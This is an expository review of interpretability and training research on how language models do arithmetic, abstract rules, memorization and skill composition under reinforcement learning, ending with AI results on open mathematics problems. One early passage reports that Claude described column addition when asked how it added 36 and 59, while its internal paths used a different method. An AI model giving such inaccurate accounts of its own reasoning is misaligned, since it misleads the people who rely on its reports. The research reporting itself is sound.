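Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to produce "the sum is near 92". The other path detects only that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and a feature that works like an entry in an addition table produces "the sum ends in 5". The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

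This method gives the exact answer as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. If the estimate were 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be wrong. The margin is still 5 for larger numbers, so for a sum near 500,000 the estimate would have to be accurate to one part in 100,000. Column addition avoids this problem because each column involves only two digits and a carry.

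When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it said that it added the ones column (6 and 9), carried the 1, then added the tens column. The internal paths that produced its one-word answer did not use this method. The model had evidently learned to explain addition from text about addition, separately from learning to add. If it wrote out the columns before answering, it might well follow them, but that would be a different computation, spread over several passes.

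The model also uses the last-digit path outside written arithmetic. The same feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The year before the journal's first volume ends in 9, so adding 36 gives a year ending in 5, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model therefore reuses the circuit in different contexts, although the circuit itself is a memorized table entry.

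Claude also reused its addition features inside a nested expression. For (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 promoted the answer 9 by default. Other features, which responded to the form of the expression, made later parts of the network use 9 as an intermediate value, and the model answered 27. The recursion is only two levels deep, but the model did both operations in one pass.

### A collection of heuristics

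In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four open models down to individual neurons: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In their running example, Llama3-8B answers 226 − 68 with the single token 158. One neuron is strongly active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the probability of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. A rule about last digits would narrow the range to 158, 168 and 178, and a neuron for a different range could then favor 158. The model gets the answer from the combined small effects of such neurons rather than from any single one.

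In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on an arithmetic operation. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to a heuristic that Nikankin and colleagues had defined. Removing the neurons for one heuristic cut accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The model still solved many of these problems because several heuristics support each answer. Removing neurons from all the heuristics that applied to a particular problem reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number from heuristics that didn't apply.

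Problems the model got wrong had slightly more matching heuristics on average than problems it got right, but the heuristics' combined contribution to the right answer was a little weaker. Saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from earlier in training showed no sign of a different method that the heuristics later replaced.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a collection of heuristics rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers. The heuristics can solve problems that never occurred in training, so they do more than retrieve answers. But they apply to particular ranges and patterns of numbers and don't generalize to numbers of arbitrary size, which makes them a sophisticated form of pattern reuse. The result may depend on how these models split up text, since each represents a number like 226 as one token. A model that reads and writes one digit at a time might learn something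 closer to column addition.

Writing digits one at a time has its own difficulty, because the first digit of a sum can depend on a carry that starts at the far right. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, show that models handle this with a heuristic that looks only one digit ahead. In 147 + 255, the hundreds add up to 3 and the tens to 9, so the first digit is 4 if the ones produce a carry and 3 if they don't. The ones add up to 12, which makes the answer 402, but the heuristic doesn't use them. With two numbers, the next column adds up to 9 only about a tenth of the time, so the heuristic works fairly well. With four numbers, the carry into that column can be as large as 3, so any column total ending in 7, 8 or 9 is ambiguous. Baeumel and colleagues found that the heuristic fails on sums of more than two numbers.

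In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring. If a helix makes one turn every ten numbers, all numbers with the same last digit line up. They propose that models add two numbers by combining their positions on the helix, much as one adds hours on a clock. One of the three models, GPT-J, is 80.5% accurate on two-digit addition, according to the research institute IAIFI.

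Nikankin and colleagues also found heuristics in GPT-J, among other models. The two accounts may be compatible, because a neuron that responds to a range or a last digit could be getting that information from the helix. But they explain the same behavior differently, one as a single method and the other as a collection of rules. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

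### An abstract rule in three stages

Arithmetic uses symbols that occur constantly in training text. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yukang Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which it doesn't matter which symbols appear. Each prompt gives two examples of a pattern made from random tokens and asks the model to complete a third. If the examples are "cup sky cup" and "run blue run", the model should complete "tin frog" with "tin". This pattern is called ABA, and in the other pattern, ABB, the last two items match. Llama3-70B was right 95% of the time.

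Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that solve the task in order:

1. In early layers, heads at the third item of each example find the earlier item that matches it. They pass on mainly that item's position, so the second "cup" acquires the label "same as the first item".
2. In middle layers, heads at the end of the prompt collect these labels from the two examples and predict that the missing item will have the same label.
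3. In later layers, heads find the item in the unfinished example that fits the label, which is "tin", and copy it to the output.

To test this, the researchers used pairs of prompts with the same tokens in different roles. One prompt might contain "cup sky cup" and end with "tin frog", while the other contains "sky cup cup" and ends with "frog tin". The correct answer to both is "tin". If the early heads passed on only the word, patching their output for the final "cup" from the second prompt into the first would change nothing, because the word is the same. If they passed on a label, the model should process the first prompt as if its pattern were ABB and lean toward "frog". It did. Since "frog" is the wrong answer to both original prompts, the patch can't have worked by carrying over a finished answer.

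Ablation supported the same account. As the researchers removed more of the heads in any of the three groups, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. They had to remove almost all of the other heads in the same layers to get the same effect. The heads in the second group were also mostly different from induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Such copying would not solve the task, because the examples share no tokens with the item to complete.

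This is the clearest mechanism so far that resembles a general procedure, because it separates a rule from the words the rule applies to. Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued that a network does not guarantee this separation, and here it emerged in training without anyone designing it in. The separation is incomplete, though, because the labels still contain some information about the original tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest this could explain why a model's reasoning varies with the subject matter. The rule is also very simple, since it only requires detecting that two items are the same, with no nesting and no operator to apply.

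### Exceptions built on the rule

*Reason to Rote* traces how a network that has learned a rule can also memorize exceptions to it. Its small addition model trained on 40,000 four-digit sums, 5% of which had a random wrong answer. After 4,000 training steps, the model gave the correct answers even to the corrupted sums, although it had never seen those answers. It started to learn the wrong answers only after about 5,000 steps.

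For the corrupted examples, the model still computed the correct sum and then overrode it with the memorized wrong answer. The researchers could read the correct first digit from the second-to-last layer about half the time, and the wrong one only about a tenth of the time. In the last layer, the wrong digit had almost completely replaced the correct one.

For example, the model memorized 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, when the correct answer is 7564. One of the neurons involved was normally active for sums between 7,000 and 9,000. After memorization, it was still active for other sums in that range, but its activation on this problem had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. When the researchers restored the activations from before memorization, the model lost most of its memorized answers and its accuracy on new sums rose to 100%.

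The paper's other task has the model answer questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?" A model that has memorized a wrong answer could give it without identifying the mentor. Yet when the researchers erased the mentor from the activations, the model got worse at giving memorized answers too, though less so than correct ones. However, these were tiny networks trained on data with a few random errors, and memorizing an exception to a rule may differ from memorizing a passage of text.

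*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger model, OLMo-2 7B, by changing its weights instead of its activations. The researchers sorted components of the weights by curvature, which measures how sharply prediction errors grow when the weights change in a given direction. Curvature is averaged over many texts, so it is lower for a component that matters mainly for one memorized passage than for one that matters for many texts. When the researchers removed low-curvature components, the model recited much less of its training text. It also got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but it kept its general logical reasoning and its ability to find facts in a text it was given.

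Merullo and colleagues infer that arithmetic relies on narrow, specialized parts of the network, which fits the account of arithmetic as a collection of heuristics. Arithmetic may also suffer more when components are removed because it needs precision. A slightly damaged model may still pick the right conclusion of an argument but is more likely to get a digit wrong. Precision is probably not the whole explanation, though, because the researchers found that tasks suffered more when they had relied more heavily on the removed components.

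### How much the circuits explain

Circuit studies report the cases where their method worked. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They traced the paths in a simplified, 30-million-feature copy of the model that does not reproduce the original exactly, so the swap experiments on the real model are stronger evidence than the diagrams.

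Their diagrams also left out how attention heads select which tokens to attend to. This is a serious omission for relational tasks, which consist mostly of matching one item with another, and attention heads did this matching in Llama3-70B. A later post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread extends the method to include these computations and confirms some hypotheses that the earlier work could not test.

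The models in these studies are well behind the best current ones, and the tasks involve only a sum, a repeated word or a pair of facts. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) goes slightly beyond plain sums, reporting that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, which repeat in a fixed order. All of these studies examine a single pass through the network. A reasoning model may use tens of thousands of passes to solve a disguised planning problem, and a circuit for one token explains very little of how it does so.

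### Which documents an answer depends on

The training text provides a different kind of evidence. If an answer depends on one document that contains it, removing that document should make the answer less likely. Retraining a large model without each document in turn is impossible, so researchers estimate the effect with influence functions. They calculate how training on a document would nudge the model's weights and whether that nudge would make the answer more or less probable. In symbols,

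influence ≈ gₐ · H⁻¹g_d,

where g_d and gₐ are the directions in which the weights would have to move to make the document and the answer more likely. H describes the curvature, and H⁻¹ corrects for the fact that the same nudge moves some weights further than others.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) * 7 or the slope of a line through two points. The models wrote out their steps for the mathematical questions. For each question, the researchers ranked 5 million training documents by estimated influence and searched the top 500 for the answer.

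The researchers found the answer in high-ranking documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Documents that showed how to do the calculation ranked high instead. For the slope questions, a formula or a piece of code for finding a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. One was a JavaScript function that divides y2 − y1 by x2 − x1.

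A document that influenced the model's answer to one slope question also tended to influence its answers to other slope questions with different numbers. Factual questions mostly lacked this overlap. To check whether similar wording was the cause, the researchers used questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning. The overlap mostly vanished for these questions.

The missing answers are weaker evidence than the overlap. When Ruis and colleagues searched part of their sample for answers to the 20 arithmetic questions, they found results of individual steps for 13 questions but a full answer for only one. Answers that are mostly absent from the sample can't often appear among its high-ranking documents. The sample was also a small part of the training text, so a rare but important document could easily be missing. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain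 their results, because the documents that did rank high were clearly relevant.

The study makes simple retrieval an unlikely explanation for this kind of mathematics. It gives much less evidence about whether the models had a general procedure, because a model that had learned to fill new numbers into a familiar slope formula would depend on the same documents as one that could work out the formula's consequences in an unfamiliar setting.

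### Testing the influence estimates

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out that Ruis and colleagues did not check whether highly ranked documents taught the model what they seemed to teach. Sindlinger's team ran such a check on GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed every training sentence they could find that contained a particular grammatical pattern, then trained a second model on the remaining text. If only the model trained on the full text had learned the pattern, a good influence estimate should rank the removed sentences near the top.

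This worked better for some patterns than for others. For sentences such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences contained the same pattern. For reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30%, while a simple search for matching words found the right sentences every time. Many of the other influential sentences were still relevant. For instance, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy".

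Facts were harder to trace. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. In a model trained on Wikipedia, about two-thirds mentioned only one part. So a model may have depended on documents that contain an answer even if the documents ranked most influential do not.

This casts more doubt on the exact percentages in the Command R study than on the contrast between facts and mathematics. Ruis and colleagues used the same method for both, so an error could create the difference only if it affected mathematics much more than facts. They had also removed influential documents from a 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data, and its accuracy dropped more than when they removed documents at random. But that test did not cover the much larger set of text used in the first stage of training.

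Retraining is the best check, but it takes a lot of compute even for small models. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, needed about 5,700 GPU-hours to test influence estimates for grammar. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) also warns that any single method may give an incomplete view of which data influenced a model.

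### Memorization one token at a time

A chain of thought can contain both copied phrases and real calculation, and a single score for the whole answer can't separate them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, score each token separately. At each position they take the model's 20 most probable tokens and check how often each follows the preceding words in a large body of training text. If the model's ranking matches the ranking by frequency, the token gets a high score for local memorization. Two similar scores measure links with the question and with earlier parts of the answer.

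In one example, OLMo 2 13B had to count how often the word "pitanga" occurred in a list, and it incorrectly wrote "appearing 5 times". The local score for the 5 was 0.81, compared with 0.24 for the earlier output and 0.03 for the question. "Appearing 5" is a common phrase, and the model seems to have completed it instead of counting.

Across four tasks, the local score was the highest of the three for 44% to 67% of wrong tokens, with the 67% on ordinary word problems. One of the three scores has to be highest even when the model copied nothing, so this does not mean that memorization caused 67% of the errors on those problems. The scores are correlations, and a model trained to predict text will often prefer common continuations when they are also correct. The scores do have some value for finding mistakes. In a faulty step, the token with the highest score was wrong 31% of the time, compared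 with 14% for a token chosen at random.

Memorization helped on familiar problems but hurt on unfamiliar ones. On the usual versions, correct steps had higher memorization scores than incorrect ones. On versions with rarer numbers or formats, such as word problems in binary, the incorrect steps had higher scores. Accuracy on word problems fell from 82.0% on the usual versions to 25.6% on the rarer ones, though binary numbers and decimals also make the arithmetic harder.

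Writing out the steps sometimes kept the model from using what it had memorized. OLMo 2 capitalized book titles correctly 87.5% of the time when it answered at once, but 26.7% of the time when it went through the title step by step. It had probably seen many of the titles, correctly capitalized, in training. When it had to capitalize only the first letter of the last word, remembering familiar titles wouldn't help, and the step-by-step answers were slightly more accurate, at 53.1% against 47.8%.

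## Reinforcement-learning experiments on combining skills

A model trained on text learns to continue what somebody else wrote. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model writes its own solution without being shown a method, a program checks the final answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. If the model then solves problems it used to fail, it may have built a new procedure or started using an existing one more often.

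A widely used algorithm called GRPO has the model attempt each problem several times. The reward r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and each attempt gets the score

A = (r − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in attempts with positive scores more probable and those in the others less probable. If all 16 attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

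### What a model can do in many attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model, which has not yet had reinforcement learning, solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@100 is 99.4%. After training, it solves six of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the other four. Its pass@1 rises to 54%, but its pass@100 falls to 60%. The base model does better when each problem gets 18 or more attempts.

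In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

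Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning helps a model find solutions more efficiently but gives it no new ones, and even makes it lose some. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they checked only two problems. In contrast, distillation, in which a model trains on worked solutions from a stronger one, raised accuracy no matter how many attempts the model was given.

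Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k when k is large. Answers in the AIME, a mathematics competition used in these tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 grade-school problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems, compared with 23 and 4 for the trained model. Base models also caught up on programming problems, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck. Guessing probably raises some of the scores, but it doesn't explain the overall result.

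However, a method that a model uses successfully once in a thousand attempts is far from a general procedure. Even if reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely, it could make the model use such a method reliably.

Other researchers replied that the training was too short or the problems too easy. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites ProRL, a study in which longer training extended what a model could do on letter puzzles that the base model did poorly on. Researchers who thought the problems were too easy argued that training a model on problems it can already solve in a few attempts is unlikely to teach it anything new.

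### Composing invented functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this second objection in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using 25 functions that transform strings. One removes repeated neighboring letters, so "hello" becomes "helo". Another adds the reversed string to the end. Applying them in that order turns "hello" into "helooleh", while the opposite order gives "heloleh". The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so the model couldn't guess what they did.

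In the first stage, Yuan and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the individual functions. They showed it each function's definition, collected its correct worked answers, and then trained it on those answers with the definitions removed, so that it had to learn what each function's name meant.

In the second stage, the prompts gave only the functions' names, and the model received a reward when its final string was correct. One version trained on single functions, another on two nested functions, and a third on a mixture of both. The nested training problems used only some of the functions, and the tests nested the others, so the model couldn't succeed by memorizing particular pairs.

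Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on problems with two nested functions (depth 2) and near zero from depth 3 on. When training included problems with two nested functions, accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% at depth 3 and from 1% to about 15% at depth 4, although the model had never received a reward for any problem deeper than depth 2.

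Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning on the same two-function problems. This method keeps the model's correct solutions and trains on them as ordinary text. It reached 15% at depth 2 and at most 2.6% at depth 3, compared with 64% and 27% for reinforcement learning.

The pass@k results fit both sides of the dispute. At depths 1 and 2, the base model caught up with the trained model as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. At depth 5, the trained model's lead widened from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024.

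This experiment bears directly on recursion because each level nests one more function inside another, and the model has to pass each result outward. The model's errors changed as one would expect if it had learned to do this. At depth 3, more than half of the base model's answers ignored the nesting altogether, for example by applying only one function. After reinforcement learning on nested problems, the model no longer made this error, and its most common mistake was getting a single function wrong.

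The learned procedure is still far from general. An accuracy of 64% at depth 2 corresponds to about 80% per function. If that rate stayed constant, accuracy would be 51% at depth 3 and 41% at depth 4, well above the actual results. The extra drop may come partly from string length, since several functions make the string longer. One puts two brackets on each side of every letter, so the next function receives a string five times as long.

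The first stage may also have caused some of the problem that the second stage solved. It trained the model on about 116,000 answers that each applied a single function, which could have taught it to stop after one. Llama had surely seen a lot of code with nested function calls before the experiment, so reinforcement learning may have restored an ability that the first stage had suppressed.

Some of the skill carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basic skills of both tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning only on the string task. Its accuracy on Countdown with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35%. A model that had learned to compose string functions but not the basics of Countdown failed completely at the game.

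### A first success to reward

Later experiments found that knowing the individual skills is often not enough to combine them. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. F turns 48213 into 82134, and G then turns that into 12134, because 8 + 3 = 11. Each test problem was a sequence of two to four operations that included both F and G.

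Qu taught three small models both operations separately until they were essentially perfect. None solved any of 150 mixed problems in 64 attempts per problem. Qu then gave some copies of the models 100 or 300 worked examples of mixed problems before applying the same reinforcement learning to every copy. The table shows accuracy on one attempt before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | No mixed examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
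|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% | 75.1% → 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 19.2% → 86.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 96.0% → 98.9% |

Gemma learned without any mixed examples because it could already solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning. Those few chance successes were enough for reinforcement learning to build on. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar result for chains of algebra problems. After supervised training on two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts, but it produced no improvement without the two-part examples.

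*Select and Improve* describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The two are compatible if Yuan's model already solved a few nested problems before the second stage, which it must have, since otherwise there would have been nothing to reward.

Partial credit can also give reinforcement learning a starting point. The *RL Grokking Recipe* paper introduces DELTA, a set of programming problems that includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game about factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a written language for the factories and designed new puzzles, such as accepting only tapes that contain the sequence green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct made 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles of this type and solved none. If its average success rate had been as high as one in 4,000, it would probably have solved at least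 one.

The model learned nothing when Sun and colleagues rewarded only complete solutions. They then gave credit for the share of test cases that a program passed, and after about 100 steps they switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about another 450 steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100%. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than pick out solutions that the base model already produces at a practical rate. But the same method failed on a harder type of puzzle, where the model earned some partial credit but never found a complete solution.

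### Known pretraining data

The models in these experiments had all trained on large amounts of text before they learned the new skills. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this by training a transformer from scratch on a made-up system of symbols. Its rules replace short strings with single symbols. If "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The training data contained only single steps like these. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the transformer had to reduce long strings to one symbol and received a reward if that symbol was correct.

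On the harder problems, the ordinary steps did not fit within the 256-token limit. The base model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts by merging steps, for example going straight from "bae" to "a". Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step against the rules, and an increasing share of these shortcuts were valid.

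So the network developed steps that were not in its training data. But the hard problems were hard only because of the token limit, and the base model might have solved many of them with a higher limit. The network learned a shorter way to do a calculation whose individual steps it could already perform.

The same study offers an explanation for rejection fine-tuning's poor results on the string functions. Suppose an invalid step appears in 1 of 4 successful attempts and 9 of 12 failed ones. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to copy the successful solutions, including the invalid step. GRPO makes the step less likely because it appears in a larger share of the failures than of the successes. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiments, rejection fine-tuning produced many more invalid shortcuts.

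Networks developed valid shortcuts sooner and more often if their earlier training data contained several reductions in a row. When the researchers kept the overall share of reductions the same but made consecutive reductions rarer, the networks did much worse.

Abdulsalam and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits written with unfamiliar names for the gates. Again, the ordinary steps were too long for the harder problems. At four increasing levels of difficulty, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 attempts, while its starting version rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts. The trained model also correctly simplified "X or (Y xor Y)" to X on 7 of 9 circuits, although training had never demonstrated or required this step. But Qwen's earlier training probably included the same identity in ordinary notation, so this evidence is weaker than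 that from the experiment with made-up symbols.

### Which skills carried over

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning on combined tasks improved both those tasks and the single operations within them, while training on single operations improved those operations but did little for combined tasks. The operations acted on data structures such as lists. A single operation might insert 4 into the list 1, 2, 3. A combined task might insert 4, delete the first item and then insert 5, and ask for the final list.

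Training on combined problems has a similar benefit in ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins problems so that solving each one requires the answer to the one before. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 40.3% when trained on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%.

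This helps to explain the poor results on combining skills in OMEGA, the mathematics benchmark that pairs greatest common divisors with polynomials. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs of separate skills. Accuracy on recognizing rotated polygons, for example, rose by nearly 70 points from 13%. But accuracy rose by 6 points or less on most types of problems that combined two skills, and it did not rise at all on the type about polynomial divisors. Yuan and colleagues point out that this training never rewarded combining skills. OMEGA's combinations are also harder than nested functions, because its designers chose problems that can't be solved by applying one skill after the other.

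DELTA got a better result without rewarding the model for combining skills. In another group of its problems, the model writes a program that simulates a ball bouncing inside a polygon. After training on separate features, such as gravity and a moving container, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 60% to 70% of the problems that combined two of them, up from almost none. Sun and colleagues suggest that skills are easier to combine in code because a program can often include the code for both.

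Models had mixed results on harder versions of familiar problems. In OMEGA, training on easy logic grids raised accuracy by 61 points on easy grids and 53 points on harder ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 points on easy problems and 8 points on harder ones. Accuracy on the hardest greatest-common-divisor problems stayed at 3% even when training included every easier level. The model trained on bouncing-ball problems solved 70% to 85% of them at its training level, but less than 10% at the hardest level tested.

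The shape of a nested problem affects how well models solve it, as does its depth. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied the expressions that models wrote for Countdown. The models learned to use expression shapes absent from training, but they mastered shallow, balanced ones first. At the same depth, they had more trouble when most of the nesting was on the right, as in 9 − (8 − (6 − 2)). This may be because the model has to write the outer operations before it reaches the innermost one. He et al. found the largest drop in performance on tasks that split into branches and later combine the results. Even models trained on such tasks got much worse as the problems grew.

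He and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning held up better on longer problems than supervised training on step-by-step solutions. This advantage may depend on the supervised data, since the small network trained on supervised steps to run MicroPy programs handled runs far longer than those in its training.

Trained skills transferred worst to problems that required a new strategy. In OMEGA's test on matrix rank, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 56 points on the familiar kind of problem, but accuracy fell from 70% to 40% on problems designed to need a different approach. The only clear improvement among OMEGA's tests of new strategies was 10 points, and it came from easy cases where the old method still worked. In DELTA, the bouncing-ball model's accuracy stayed near zero on starting positions that make the ball repeat its path exactly.

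Reinforcement learning can't reward an approach the model never tries, and a model that keeps earning rewards with its usual method is unlikely to try another. The Manufactoria puzzles also required an unfamiliar strategy. The model learned it, but it had 742 of those puzzles to practice on and received partial credit until it could solve one.

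## Results on open problems and unfamiliar games

A model can't have retrieved the solution to an unsolved problem from its training data, but it may have retrieved the methods, since most new proofs combine known techniques. An open problem therefore tests how far a model can get with what mathematicians already know.

It can be hard to tell whether a problem is open. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, Gowers (2026) recalls that many early AI "solutions" to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős were answers the model had found in the literature. Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, then got a piece of PhD-level research from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in about an hour, without giving it any serious mathematical help.

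Few mathematicians now doubt that models can solve open problems. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields medallists who object to AI companies' use of open problems as a benchmark. Even these critics write that models can solve major outstanding problems in many fields.

### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

A 3-SAT problem is to find values for n true-or-false variables that satisfy a set of conditions, each involving at most three variables, such as "A or B or not C". Trying every combination of values takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, is the conjecture that there is a constant c greater than zero such that even the fastest algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps.

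The algorithm that OpenAI published in October 2026 breaks this limit. As Computational Complexity reports, its exponent is at most a constant times

n × (log log n) / √(log n).

The factor multiplying n shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the running time eventually falls below 2ᶜⁿ for every positive c. But the factor shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it is still about 0.97 for a million variables, so the result matters for theory but probably not for practical solvers. The result also does not improve on known algorithms for some other hard problems, such as the Traveling Salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

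Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a second refutation and describes how the company got it. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. It wrote 14 million tokens, more than 200 times the limit on answers in the planning tests with random names. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

Both companies also produced versions of their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step, so nobody has to trust the models' own explanations of why the algorithms work. People also understood the argument quickly. The computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof within days.

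Anthropic's list of 92 references gives some clues about how original the proof is, which a Lean check can't show. The list includes several papers on tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions, and three works on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. One of the tensor papers, from 2024, proves that a conjecture about tensors and a conjecture about the difficulty of a covering problem can't both be true, so researchers had already linked tensors to questions of this kind. The list doesn't record how the model had the idea, and some of the papers may be there only as background. Still, the most natural reading is that the algorithm is new but has many old parts. The fact that two companies' models refuted the hypothesis independently at about the same time also supports this reading, because it would be a strange coincidence if the idea had been far from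 anything in the literature.

### Coloring lines without making a triangle

In early August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems. One concerns the Ramsey number R(3, 3, …, 3), with k threes. This is the smallest number of points that guarantees a triangle of a single color when a line joins every pair of points and each line has one of k colors.

A simple construction avoids these triangles on 2ᵏ points. It gives each point a different label of k zeros and ones, and colors each line by the first position where its endpoints' labels differ. A single-color triangle would need three labels with three different symbols at the same position, which is impossible with only two symbols.

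*What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) describes an improvement that amounts to using five symbols and two colors for each position. It works because two colors can join every pair of five points without a single-color triangle, if one color is used for the sides of a pentagon and the other for its diagonals. With k colors there are k/2 positions, so the construction covers 5ᵏᐟ² points, or about 2.24ᵏ.

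In both constructions, each extra color multiplies the number of points by a fixed factor on average. OpenAI's proof shows that the Ramsey number grows faster than any exponential, although many mathematicians had believed that nothing could do fundamentally better than these constructions.

Gowers had not necessarily expected to see this problem solved in his lifetime. The model found a construction that worked, but the general direction was not new. Gowers had worked on the problem long ago and concentrated on what turned out to be the right approach, which was to look for sparser but more intricate sets of lines for each color. Another problem on the list was to find a non-sofic group, an algebraic structure that permutations of finite sets can't approximate. The literature already contained several proposals for building one. Gowers reports that a common reaction among experts to AI solutions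 of this sort is amazement, followed by the realization that the approach was not all that novel and that a suitable specialist could have found it with the right small hint.

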